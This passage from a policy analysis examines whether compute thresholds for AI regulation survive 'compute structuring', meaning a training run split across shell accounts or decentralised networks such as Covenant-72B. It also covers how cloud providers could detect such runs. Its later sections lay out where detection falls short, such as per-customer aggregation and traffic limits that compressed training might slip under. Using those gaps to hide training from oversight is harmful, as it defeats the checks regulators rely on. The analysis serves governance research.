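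Like a compute threshold, the $10,000 cash threshold covers more activity over time, in its case because of inflation. But $9,900 buys less each year, while a training run just under a compute threshold tends to produce a more capable model each year.

Ball also argued that know-your-customer rules would teach people how to avoid them. Checking every customer of every data center would be a huge burden, so officials exempt small customers, usually those below a set amount of compute. Someone who wants to stay anonymous then knows to divide a training run into pieces below that amount, perhaps as few as three or four. Ball did not expect OpenAI or another leading company to do this, but asked what would happen if a less visible actor did. He acknowledged uncertainties, including whether developers could train one model across data centers owned by different companies, and he thought training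 on thousands or millions of home computers unlikely. Still, almost everyone in AI research has a reason to make split training work. Large companies need power from several sites, universities want to pool their few hundred chips, and Chinese developers face US export controls.

Ball expected government attempts to control AI to end like the War on Drugs, with much of AI development moving out of sight. He wanted governments to build the institutions and skills to keep order without controlling AI, including by using it well themselves. He accepted a threshold as a temporary way to identify the models of the four largest developers, which is close to how Erben and colleagues would use one.

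In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, mainly because of what enforcing it would require. They use the term for any policy that tries to limit who can obtain powerful AI. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, they argue, and malicious actors can ignore licensing rules. Monitoring the data centers where developers train models becomes less practical as training gets cheaper, so keeping the restrictions effective would take "increasingly draconian measures." They add that if only a few companies could build powerful models, many products would rely on the same ones and share their flaws, and only those companies' employees would have the access that safety research requires.

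In a 2026 essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent in AI to enriched uranium, which bombs require and which made nuclear nonproliferation somewhat enforceable, though enormously costly. Sastry and colleagues would presumably answer that advanced chips are the equivalent. Kapoor and Narayanan accept export controls on chips as a modest way for a country to keep its lead, but don't think they can stop a dangerous capability from spreading, since public models trail the best ones by "at most a few months." To enforce nonproliferation seriously, governments would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones, and license what companies may release. They ask supporters of nonproliferation to say which restrictions would go too far. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software and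 opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled those restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online commerce.

The two critics prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks and recover from them. For computer security, this includes paying people to report flaws and helping hospitals, schools and power grids find theirs. For biological weapons, it includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. The critics don't promise a smooth transition, and recall that 15-year-olds took down leading e-commerce sites in the early days of the internet. They also concede that the US government has been bad at the coordinated, well-funded policymaking that resilience requires. This is a serious gap in their case, because rejecting an intrusive regime may in practice leave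 very little in its place.

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance at Georgia Tech, argues in *Rethinking AI Governance* (2024) that what people call AI is an outgrowth of ordinary computing, and that governing it would require control over chips, cloud providers, networks, data and software. He warns that some proposals would involve "extraordinary centralizations of power" that could backfire on the people who made them. In a later paper, *It's Just Distributed Computing*, he equates governing AI capabilities with "total control of distributed computing." He would instead regulate particular applications, so that the rules for a medical tool, for example, depended on its medical use and not on the compute behind it.

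These arguments matter more for some policies than for others. California's SB 53 makes a few large companies publish safety plans and report incidents, and it does not try to keep a capability away from anybody. A reporting law like this can achieve most of its purpose even if it misses an occasional small developer. Kapoor and Narayanan count transparency and auditing among the measures that both sides support. Their warning about escalation applies most to a regime like Barnett's, which fails if one group anywhere trains a forbidden model.

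### Using controls to buy time

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explains in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* why people who agree on the facts can disagree about compute controls. She separates policies aimed at the frontier, meaning the most advanced systems at any given time, from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as the ability to help a novice make smallpox. The cost of reaching the frontier keeps rising, so a government can focus on a few huge projects. The cost of any fixed capability falls quickly once someone has reached it. Export controls can reduce the number of players able to build a world-class cluster, but they cannot stop someone who runs eight chips in a basement.

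She illustrates where fixed-capability controls lead by imagining that the amount of uranium needed for a nuclear weapon kept shrinking. At first governments could watch large stocks and enrichment plants. Eventually they would scrutinize anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The regime would become both more invasive and less effective. She therefore rejects a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI from malicious actors indefinitely by tracking chips, locking down model weights and building safeguards into models.

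Toner still sees a role for governments. She calls the period between a capability's first appearance at the frontier and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer." During this period, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do, and can repair infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment, and expand disease monitoring and vaccine production. Governments can lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier and by delaying their spread for a limited time. She welcomes the lag between private frontier models and their open equivalents because it gives defenders time to prepare.

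*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes how greater efficiency lets more actors reach a given level of performance but also improves what the largest developers can do with their compute. The largest developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones. Governments have reason to watch these developers closely, even if small actors later gain the same capabilities, because they can learn from the developers' discoveries what to prepare for.

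In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue that limiting who develops AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, and that it blocks beneficial uses along with harmful ones. They would supplement it with adaptation, which reduces the expected harm from a given spread of a capability. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, Sytsma (2026) of RAND, a US research institute, also treats controls as a way to gain limited time, and would use that time to build defenses and address the other inputs needed to turn a capability into harm, which may stay scarce after the models are widely available.

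In practice this position is close to Kapoor and Narayanan's, and the main difference is how long a delay the controls provide. In two years, a government could rebuild a good deal of its cyber defenses. In three months, it could do little beyond warning people. Toner admits that very fast progress could bring several new threats at once, and that she would be pessimistic about society's chances in that case. She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and has much less confidence in adaptation to the risk of AI systems escaping human control. She sees some promise in controls aimed at the frontier, such as chip features that could help verify an agreement on advanced AI between the United States and China.

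### Decentralised development as a safeguard

Some researchers think the small actors exempted by compute thresholds protect against the large companies. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Alexander Long (2024) argues that the cost of frontier training is producing an oligopoly. If a few companies supply the models behind most AI tutors, for example, they will shape how students understand politics and economics. Smaller countries will use models whose design they cannot influence. Long doesn't expect open-weight releases to solve this, because no company can keep giving away something that costs hundreds of millions of dollars to make.

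He proposes that many people train a model together and receive ownership in proportion to the compute they contribute. Volunteers could not supply enough. Folding@Home, in which people lent their computers to protein research, peaked at roughly one three-hundredth of the capacity of the chips Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. But Bitcoin mining, which pays participants, drew about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, some seventy times what Meta's chips would use. Mining machines do not do the arithmetic that training needs, so the comparison shows only how much hardware and power a reward can attract.

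Long argues that such a model would be safer because everyone could see its data and methods, so nobody could secretly plant harmful behavior in it. Contributors would also have less reason to race one another. No one could download the complete model, so a malicious user acting alone couldn't strip out its safeguards, as they can with an open-weight model. This last protection depends on technology that did not exist when he wrote. He found no system that combined all the properties that large-scale decentralised training needs, and no effective way to prove that contributors had done frontier-scale work correctly. He also works for Pluralis Research, a startup in this field, so he has a stake in the answer.

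Kryś and colleagues accept some of the benefits without taking a side. Wider access could keep people and countries from losing economic and political power, and owners of private data might contribute to training without handing the data to a company. They would weigh the added risks against the added benefits. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defenses improve.

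Long himself raises the most serious objection, the "No-Off Problem." The owner of a data center can cut its power, but a network of thousands of paid contributors keeps running as long as enough of them stay, and a more valuable model gives them more reason to stay. Outsiders might sabotage training by joining and submitting false results, but this would work less well the better the network verifies contributions. Governments might then have to disrupt communications physically. Such a network would also fit poorly with today's AI laws, which rely on developers to report on themselves, because no single organization would be the developer. Regulators would have to deal with the contributors, many of them individuals.

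### The questions that divide them

1. Can a developer split a large training run into small ones at an acceptable cost? Ball expects researchers to keep making this easier, while Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to stay ahead regardless.
2. Can cloud providers detect a training run that someone has split among them? If so, a threshold could survive compute structuring without imposing much on genuinely small customers.
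3. Can governments track chips that dealers sell in small lots? Barnett's plan depends on it, and he would limit such sales partly because tracking gets harder as the chips spread.
4. How fast does the compute needed for a given capability fall? The answer determines how long a fixed threshold stays useful and how long Toner's adaptation buffer lasts.
5. What can small actors do with open-weight models that somebody else paid to train?
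6. If small actors do become dangerous, would governments have to watch individuals, or could defenses and control over other inputs keep the harm tolerable?

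## Whether a large training run can be split into small ones

The parts of a training run depend on one another, unlike the parts of a divided cash deposit. Each step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced, so anyone doing one part needs the results of the others.

A developer can split a training run in time, by partly training the model in one place and then passing it to another, or in space, by training copies in several places at once and merging them during the run. Passing the model along requires very little communication but takes a long time. Training copies in parallel is faster, but they must exchange data, and researchers have spent several years reducing the amount.

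### Handing on a half-trained model

Developers already save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a hardware failure. Anyone with a checkpoint, the training code and the remaining data can continue the run on other chips and under another company's name without making the finished model worse. A checkpoint that includes the data the training software needs to resume is a few times larger than the finished model, but a courier could still carry it on a hard drive.

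Splitting a large training run into parts done one after another takes too long unless each part uses a large number of chips. Suppose a hundred shell companies each do, in turn, a hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP run that 29,000 H100s could finish in a hundred days. If each company rents 290 chips, its share takes a hundred days and the whole run takes 27 years. With 2,900 chips each, the run takes almost three years, by which time competitors will have released several generations of better models. To finish the run in a hundred days, each company must rent all 29,000 chips for a day, which any provider would recognize as a large order.

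Splitting a run over time therefore evades a rule based only on each customer's total FLOP, but not one based on how many chips a customer uses at once. This kind of splitting is more practical for smaller runs.

### Copies that train in parallel

A developer who wants to train a model quickly on small clusters has to run them simultaneously. The usual method is data parallelism. Each site holds a full copy of the model and calculates a gradient from its own share of a batch of text. The gradient is a list with one number per parameter, giving the direction and size of the change that would reduce the model's errors. The sites average their gradients and all make the same adjustment, so the result matches what one big cluster would have produced. But they have to average the gradients for every parameter after every batch.

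*How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how long it would take to send the data needed to train DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over a home internet connection. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a language model processes) in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 updates. For each update, a site has to send one 32-bit number per parameter and receive one back, or about 43 trillion bits. That takes about eight days over a home connection that uploads 60 megabits a second (Mbps), so 235,000 updates would take about 5,000 years. Faster chips wouldn't help, because the estimate doesn't include any computing time.

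### Fewer and smaller exchanges

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training), which does not require the copies to always match. Each site trains its copy alone on its own data for H steps, then sends only the difference between the shared parameters it started from, θ, and its current parameters, θₘ. A coordinator averages the differences from all M sites, Δ = (1/M) Σ (θ − θₘ), and treats the average as one large gradient, updating the shared model to θ_new = θ − αΔ, where α is the step size. Every site starts the next round from the updated model.

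With α set to 1, this amounts to averaging the copies. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that DiLoCo's inventors got much better models by adding momentum, which carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds.

Exchanging results only once every H updates cuts the traffic by a factor of H. In the original experiments, H could be as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality. With H at 500, DeepSeek-V3's 235,000 updates would need only 470 exchanges, and the 5,000 years would shrink to about ten.

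Developers can also make each exchange smaller. Rounding every number from 32 bits to 4 cuts the traffic by another factor of eight, which brings the ten years down to a little over one. Sending only the largest changes cuts it further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the startup Covenant AI used a version of this to train the model of that name. Out of every 4,096 values, each site sent the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. That averages 14 bits for every 64 values, compared with 2,048 bits in a full exchange, so the message was 146 times smaller. Each site kept a record of what it left out and added most of it to its next update, so small changes got through eventually.

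At that rate of compression, one exchange for the 671-billion-parameter model would take about 80 minutes over the 60 Mbps link, and all 470 exchanges would take less than a month. But nobody has shown that 500 local steps and 146-fold compression work together on a model of this size. Covenant AI took only 30 steps between exchanges. With 30 steps, the DeepSeek example would need about 7,800 exchanges, or more than a year of sending data.

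Even that year need not delay the run much, because the sites can keep computing while data travels. A 2025 version of the method, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the parameters into fragments and synchronizes them in turn. Each site keeps training and swaps in a merged fragment when it arrives, a step or two late, with little effect on quality. Communication then slows the run only if it takes longer than the computing it overlaps with. Epoch AI estimates that Streaming DiLoCo, with 4-bit numbers, needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

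In April 2026 Google went further with Decoupled DiLoCo, in which sites no longer wait for one another. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the merged result. Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second (Gbps), more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronization would have allowed. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method cut the required bandwidth from 198 Gbps to 0.84 Gbps.

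The method also tolerates unreliable and mismatched hardware. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a run on 1.2 million chips, each of which failed about once a year. Eight loosely connected groups spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training, even when the conventional system could continue with fewer chips after a failure. The researchers also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run, and in another test added chips when they became available and released them later, without hurting the model. This matters for compute structuring, perhaps as much as the savings in bandwidth, because someone who collects chips through many fronts will probably end up with several kinds, on rentals that start and stop at different times.

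### What splitting costs

When copies of a model train separately, they diverge, and their average is worse than a single model trained on all the data together. The gap grows with the number of copies. Using experiments by Google researchers, Epoch AI estimates that training at eight sites instead of one takes about 1.5 times the compute to reach the same quality. If each further eightfold increase in sites multiplies the compute by 1.5 again, 64 sites need 2.25 times the compute and 10,000 sites about six times. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive.

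Google's newer results look better. Douillard, Rush and colleagues tested models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and found that training split across eight groups matched ordinary training on standard benchmarks. Douillard reports an average score of 64.1%, against 64.4% for ordinary training. These results may be compatible with a 1.5-fold compute penalty, since a 1.5-fold change in compute usually moves benchmark scores only a little. But the researchers also found that the method does better, relative to ordinary training, as models get larger. If that continues, the sixfold figure is too pessimistic.

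Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, a modelling study from Barnett's institute, that a determined developer could split training runs above today's legal thresholds among small sites, at a cost that rises steeply with scale. He fitted the study's model to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated to AI models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He considers the general finding robust but the precise figures very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

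The penalty also weakens the motive for compute structuring under the laws now in force, because their thresholds count operations regardless of how good the resulting model is. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, training across a hundred sites takes about 2.5 times as much compute as training at one. A developer who secretly spread 10^26 FLOP over a hundred sites would get a model about as good as one from an ordinary run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which anyone can do openly in California without taking on any duties under its law. Secrecy benefits the developer only above about 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cost roughly $390 million at the 2024 price of about $155 million per 10^26 FLOP. An equally good model would cost $155 million to train in one place.

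SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million, as Rahman notes. A company that split its runs purely to escape that law would spend more than $200 million to avoid publishing a safety plan and reporting incidents. Under a regime like Barnett's, which would forbid the run, the same $200 million might seem worth spending.

A developer can reduce the penalty from splitting a training run by using fewer sites, but then each site is bigger and easier to notice. Launderers don't face this trade-off. A launderer who moves from a hundred deposits to a thousand pays more in fees to the people making them, but the money keeps its value.

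### Training runs over the internet

Several groups have publicly trained models this way. In late 2024 Prime Intellect, a startup, finished INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, using up to 112 H100s at as many as 14 sites. The run used DiLoCo with 100 local steps and 8-bit numbers. The sites computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged updates for about eight minutes, so they computed roughly 82% of the time.

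INTELLECT-1 was weak for its size. Epoch AI rates it about level with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which has less than a sixth as many parameters. But the smaller model was trained at around the same time with a similar amount of compute, which suggests that INTELLECT-1 was weak more because it had too little compute than because its training was split.

Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute. Up to 20 participants contributed to each round, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. Each was expected to bring at least eight B200s, a data-center chip newer than the H100. They computed for 20 minutes at a time and spent 70 seconds on each exchange, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Dean Ball wondered in 2024 whether developers could train one model across machines that belong to different companies, and Covenant AI has since trained one across machines that belong to strangers.

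The project paid the strangers through a blockchain, and it had to verify that they did the work. A validator program tested samples of their updates to see whether each one reduced the model's errors. It also checked whether these updates helped more on the data assigned to the participant than on other data. Copied updates showed no such advantage and received a negative score. The system also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate a round. In 2024 Alexander Long had found no effective way to verify frontier-scale work from untrusted contributors. Covenant AI's checks partly address this problem, but at a scale far below the frontier.

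Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with two models of similar size trained in ordinary clusters. It beat LLM360 K2, an open 65-billion-parameter model, on three of seven tests. It beat Meta's LLaMA-2-70B on two of the seven, although Meta had used almost twice as much text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic subjects on which guessing scores 25%, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, K2 65.5% and LLaMA-2-70B 65.6%. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not controlled, since the models differ in their data and training recipes. Better data may have made up for some of the performance lost by splitting the training. Even if the comparison is fair, it shows a 2026 model performing only about as well as one that Meta released in 2023.

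A large model isn't necessarily a capable one. Lidin and colleagues tested a version of Consilience, Nous Research's 40-billion-parameter model, from its first run. It scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would achieve.

All these participants used data-center chips. Pluralis Research, the startup where Long works, has tried ordinary computers. Its paper *Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards on internet connections, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days. Each participant holds only one stage of the model and passes intermediate results to the next, so a card with little memory can help train a model too large for it to hold. No participant ever has the complete model, which was one of the protections Long had proposed. But participants pass on results at every step, so the method needs heavy compression of a different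 kind. Wider models ease this problem, because the computing per stage grows with the square of the width while the traffic grows only in proportion to it.

Others have tested bigger models but have not completed runs on the same scale. DiLoCoX, another variant, can train a 107-billion-parameter model over 1 Gbps links with little loss, according to its developers, quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025).

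Covenant-72B appears to be the largest decentralised run so far, but a conventional run that started in August 2026 is much larger. In that run, Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, set out to train a model with 535 billion parameters, of which any one token uses 23 billion. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that the project has ten full-time staff and planned to train for about three months. *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), from the Chinese business news site Huxiu, reports that the run uses 11 racks of Nvidia hardware, or 792 chips, and about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That is more than five times Covenant-72B's total.

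The table compares these runs. For the decentralised runs, the compute figures use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, and the MMLU scores come from Lidin and colleagues.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Participants | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | up to 14 sites, approved in advance | 32.7% |
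| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | approved in advance | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | open to anyone, up to 20 at a time | 67.1% |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | open to anyone, 330 machines | not tested |
| Marin (2026, conventional, planned) | 535 billion, 23 billion active | about 18 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 | one project | not tested |

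### Reinforcement learning

The later stages of training are easier to divide. In reinforcement learning, the model writes many attempted answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. Most of the computing goes into writing the attempts, and a machine with a copy of the model can do that without contacting the others, even if its copy is a few updates out of date. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 collected attempts from more than 800 machines to improve an existing open model with 32 billion parameters. The machines that wrote the attempts used about four times as much compute as those that updated the model, according to Epoch AI.

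INTELLECT-2 had mixed results. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which it seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though nobody knows whether splitting the training caused this. Prime Intellect ran its next, larger project, INTELLECT-3, in a centralized setting.

California's total includes this stage, but the more of a model's compute goes into it, the less of that compute needs a large cluster.

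### Chips are scarcer than bandwidth

Epoch AI expects that developers could train much larger models over the internet with existing methods, only two of which INTELLECT-1 used. Rounding its updates to 4 bits and sending a quarter of the values would allow a model eight times larger. Developers normally increase the training data in proportion to the model, so a model eight times larger takes 64 times the compute. Sending updates while computing continues would allow roughly another doubling in size, which takes four times the compute. Together, these changes would raise INTELLECT-1's 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU threshold.

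Anyone who split a large training run into small ones would still have to find the chips for it. The largest decentralised runs that Epoch AI counted in December 2025 had used about a thousandth of the compute it estimated for the largest models of the time, such as xAI's Grok 4. Since 2020, the compute used by decentralised runs had grown about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the largest conventional runs. If both rates held, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

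The growth has probably slowed since. Covenant-72B came about 16 months after INTELLECT-1 and used eight times as much compute, or roughly a fivefold increase a year. At that rate the gap would never close. Two runs are weak evidence of a trend, but small projects tend to grow fastest at the beginning, when one more rack of chips can double their size.

Epoch AI used the same two comparisons as Long to judge how far the growth could go. Folding@home, the volunteer protein project, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP a second at its peak. A network with that speed could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in a hundred days, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4 or Llama 3. Kryś and colleagues warn that protein simulation and AI training are very different, so the figure is only a rough magnitude.

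The ceiling would be much higher if decentralised training networks could grow as large as Bitcoin's, whose equipment and buildings Epoch AI values at about $30 billion. The same money would pay for an AI data center that draws about a gigawatt, which could train a model with 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Based on both cases, Epoch AI thinks decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and that their rapid growth could last another three to six years. It does not expect them to reach the frontier this decade.

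The world has plenty of chips in principle. Epoch AI counted AI hardware equivalent to about 15.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, and the largest data center held less than 2% of it. Many of the other chips sit idle for part of the day, but their owners need a reason to lend them to strangers.

Money is the tighter limit. Kryś and colleagues estimated in July 2025 that the leading decentralised AI startups had raised a total of about $145 million. That is slightly less than the price of a single conventional 10^26 FLOP run in 2024, not counting any extra cost of splitting the run.

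### Who could split a run

The largest developers already split their training runs across sites to find enough electricity, and they do so openly because they have little reason to hide it. Kryś and colleagues list OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 1.5 among the models trained across several data centers. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips at two sites roughly 1,000 kilometers apart, and kept more than 96% of the speed it had reached at one site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites beside existing gas power plants, joined by 4,800 kilometers of fiber.

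A wealthy organization that wants secrecy, such as a state that had signed a treaty limiting AI or a company that had lost its license to train, could probably split a run too. It would need several hundred million dollars for a model well above 10^26 FLOP, engineers who know how to run low-communication training, and thousands of chips. Whether it could gather the chips unnoticed would depend partly on cloud providers and chip sellers. It could not invite the public to join, as Covenant AI did, so Epoch AI's larger projections, which assume thousands of willing contributors, don't apply to it. This case is the closest to smurfing, except that each helper has to handle a great deal of expensive hardware for months.

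Open projects are more likely to reach the thresholds first. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At the growth rate that Epoch AI measured, a decentralised run would cross that threshold about a year after Covenant AI's March 2026 report, or about two years after it at the slower recent rate. Such a project would have nothing to hide, but it would be unclear who counts as its developer. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised projects limit how far regulation can reach if enforcement relies on training taking place in large data centers.

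A small actor gains almost nothing from splitting a training run. At the 2024 price, Covenant-72B's entire compute would have cost about $750,000, so someone with $3 million could rent enough for a larger run from a single provider, with faster links and no loss of efficiency. The $3 million would buy about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold, so the run would not have to be reported. That could change as computing gets cheaper, because the same money would buy almost 10^25 FLOP at the price projected for 2029. If the EU has not raised its threshold by then, small actors will almost be able to afford a run that must be reported, which would give them a reason to split it.

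## Whether cloud providers can detect split training runs

A developer who rents chips leaves records with the cloud provider, as a depositor does with a bank. The provider knows which chips the developer used, for how many hours, and which account paid. Splitting a training run helps the developer evade oversight only if nobody can work out that several accounts, perhaps at several providers, are being used to train one model.

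### Bank rules for cloud companies

The know-your-customer duties that Egan and Heim proposed in October 2023 would apply only to customers who used more than a set number of FLOP. Providers could calculate each customer's total from their bills without seeing anyone's code or data. Egan and Heim expected the number of customers above the threshold to grow because the compute needed for training was doubling every six to twelve months.

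President Biden's executive order, issued the same month, told the Commerce Department to write rules along these lines. On January 29, 2024, the department published a proposal that would have required US providers to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. According to Lu's law journal article *Compute Monitoring* (2025), the report would have included the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses. Later in 2024, Heim, Fist, Egan and others argued that providers could also check what customers tell regulators and sometimes enforce the rules themselves.

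The proposal had still not taken effect more than two years later. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, although the proposal also rested on an order from Trump's first term. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, wrote in June that cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers or report them to the government. Providers probably know their largest customers, but CNAS considers this informal awareness a poor substitute for verification and reporting.

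### What US law covers now

Congress has focused on keeping Chinese companies away from American chips. Export controls stop them from buying the most advanced ones, but for years they could legally rent the same chips over the internet, even from data centers inside the United States. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) gives the example of INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center.

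The Remote Access Security Act would treat remote access as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, could then require licenses for it and penalize providers that broke the rules. A 2024 version passed the House but stalled in the Senate. The revised bill has also passed the House, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), but as of mid-November it had not become law. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

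Before the Senate acted, a new BIS rule took effect on November 19, 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips in data centers that provide "significant" compute to certain foreign companies. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule covers companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. Overseas data centers that serve such companies must identify their end users. BIS (2026) describes the aim as stopping companies from getting around export controls through data centers in third countries.

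This is the closest thing in US law to a know-your-customer rule for rented AI chips. But whether it applies depends on where the customer's parent company is, and it does not track the total compute that goes into a model. It would not cover an American developer who split a training run to avoid California's threshold.

Another bill, introduced in June 2026, would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). These reports would resemble suspicious activity reports, except that filing them would be voluntary.

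There appear to be no publicly known cases of a split training run evading a rule. Until November, Chinese companies could openly rent the compute they wanted, so they had no US rule to evade. Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the center of a criminal investigation, of diverting Nvidia chips to China, but that would be hardware smuggling rather than a split run. The state laws with FLOP thresholds are new and rely on developers to report themselves. The lack of cases is weak evidence that nobody has done it, because no one collects the records that would reveal a split run.

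### How providers could add up the pieces

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for finding split runs. Seferis and Fist worked through the ways a developer might split or disguise a run and checked whether their method would catch each one, but they did not test it on real customers.

The method uses measurements that providers mostly collect already for billing and maintenance. Customers have to say in advance how many machines they want, what kind, and for how long. Providers also track power use and traffic, both between machines and in and out of the data center. Some record how heavily each chip is used. The method doesn't need the customer's code or data, which providers do not collect.

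The provider first sorts each job by three quantities: total FLOP, FLOP per second, and the bandwidth between machines. If all three are above set limits, or if the customer says the job is training, the provider labels it "training." If only one or two are above the limits, the provider labels it "potentially training." If none are, the provider labels it "non-training" and does not consider it further.

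The provider then takes all of a customer's flagged jobs and looks for combinations that could be one run:

- For jobs that ran one after another, it adds up their compute.
- For jobs that ran at the same time, it adds up their compute only if they exchanged more than a set amount of data.
- It then combines both kinds, in case a developer has split a run both ways.

A combination needs inspection if its total compute C reaches the legal threshold, or if C divided by the combination's duration reaches a speed limit R.

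Seferis and Fist suggest flagging individual jobs at 10^24 FLOP to enforce a threshold of 10^26, because a provider can add up only the jobs it has noticed. If it ignored everything below 10^26, a developer could evade the threshold by splitting a run in two. With flags at 10^24, the developer would need more than a hundred pieces, and even those would attract attention if they ran fast enough or on closely linked machines.

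Much of the protection comes from the speed limit, which Seferis and Fist would set so low that nobody who stayed under it could finish a frontier model in less than three or four years. For a run of 10^26 FLOP over three years, the limit is about 2,600 H100s working at 40% of peak speed. They assume that a developer wants to finish within about 18 months, and they count a delay of three years as "effectively safe" because the best models will have improved by then. That assumption is good for a company that wants to compete, but worse for a patient group that wants a particular dangerous capability and doesn't care whether others got it first.

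### Pieces in sequence and pieces in parallel

The speed limit would catch most developers who pass a partly trained model from one account to the next, even if the provider doesn't know the accounts are connected. If a hundred shell companies took turns on a run of 10^26 operations to finish it in a hundred days, each would need about 29,000 H100s for a day, which is far above the limit and would trigger an inspection by itself.

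A split run is harder to detect when its pieces run at the same time. The same hundred companies could each rent 290 H100s, a tenth of the chips that the speed limit allows, for a hundred days. Each would use about 10^24 FLOP, just enough for a flag. The provider would have a hundred flagged accounts under different names, but the method as written adds up jobs for only one customer at a time. Someone would have to compare traffic across customers to connect them.

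Seferis and Fist think network traffic would reveal a split training run. An ordinary training job exchanges almost no data with the outside world, so a job that looks like training but keeps sending data out is suspicious. A split run's exchanges would also come at regular intervals. They discuss methods that cut communication about 500-fold, and argue that even a 1,000-fold cut would leave enough traffic to detect in a frontier run. They concede that the method fails if parallel jobs can train with almost no communication. The problem would be worse if each job could also be small.

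Low-communication training is moving toward the point where a split run's traffic would not stand out by volume alone. Training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, with ordinary data parallelism would require each site to send about 630,000 terabytes over the whole run. Covenant AI's settings, which exchange results every 30 steps and compress each exchange 146-fold, would cut this about 4,400-fold, to about 144 terabytes. Over a hundred days, that averages 130 megabits a second, about as much as 25 high-definition video streams. Nobody has shown that these settings work on a model that large.

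Seferis and Fist would set the limit on data exchange a "few orders of magnitude" below what ordinary training needs. A limit a thousand times below that level would miss the DeepSeek example at Covenant AI's settings, while one ten thousand times below it would catch it. The lower limit would also flag more customers who move data between sites for ordinary reasons.

The timing of traffic between sites may not help much either. Kryś and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1's sites exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and that a developer could vary the interval to obscure the pattern. They think a provider might still notice the volume of data and its destination addresses, but that this will be difficult unless providers share information.

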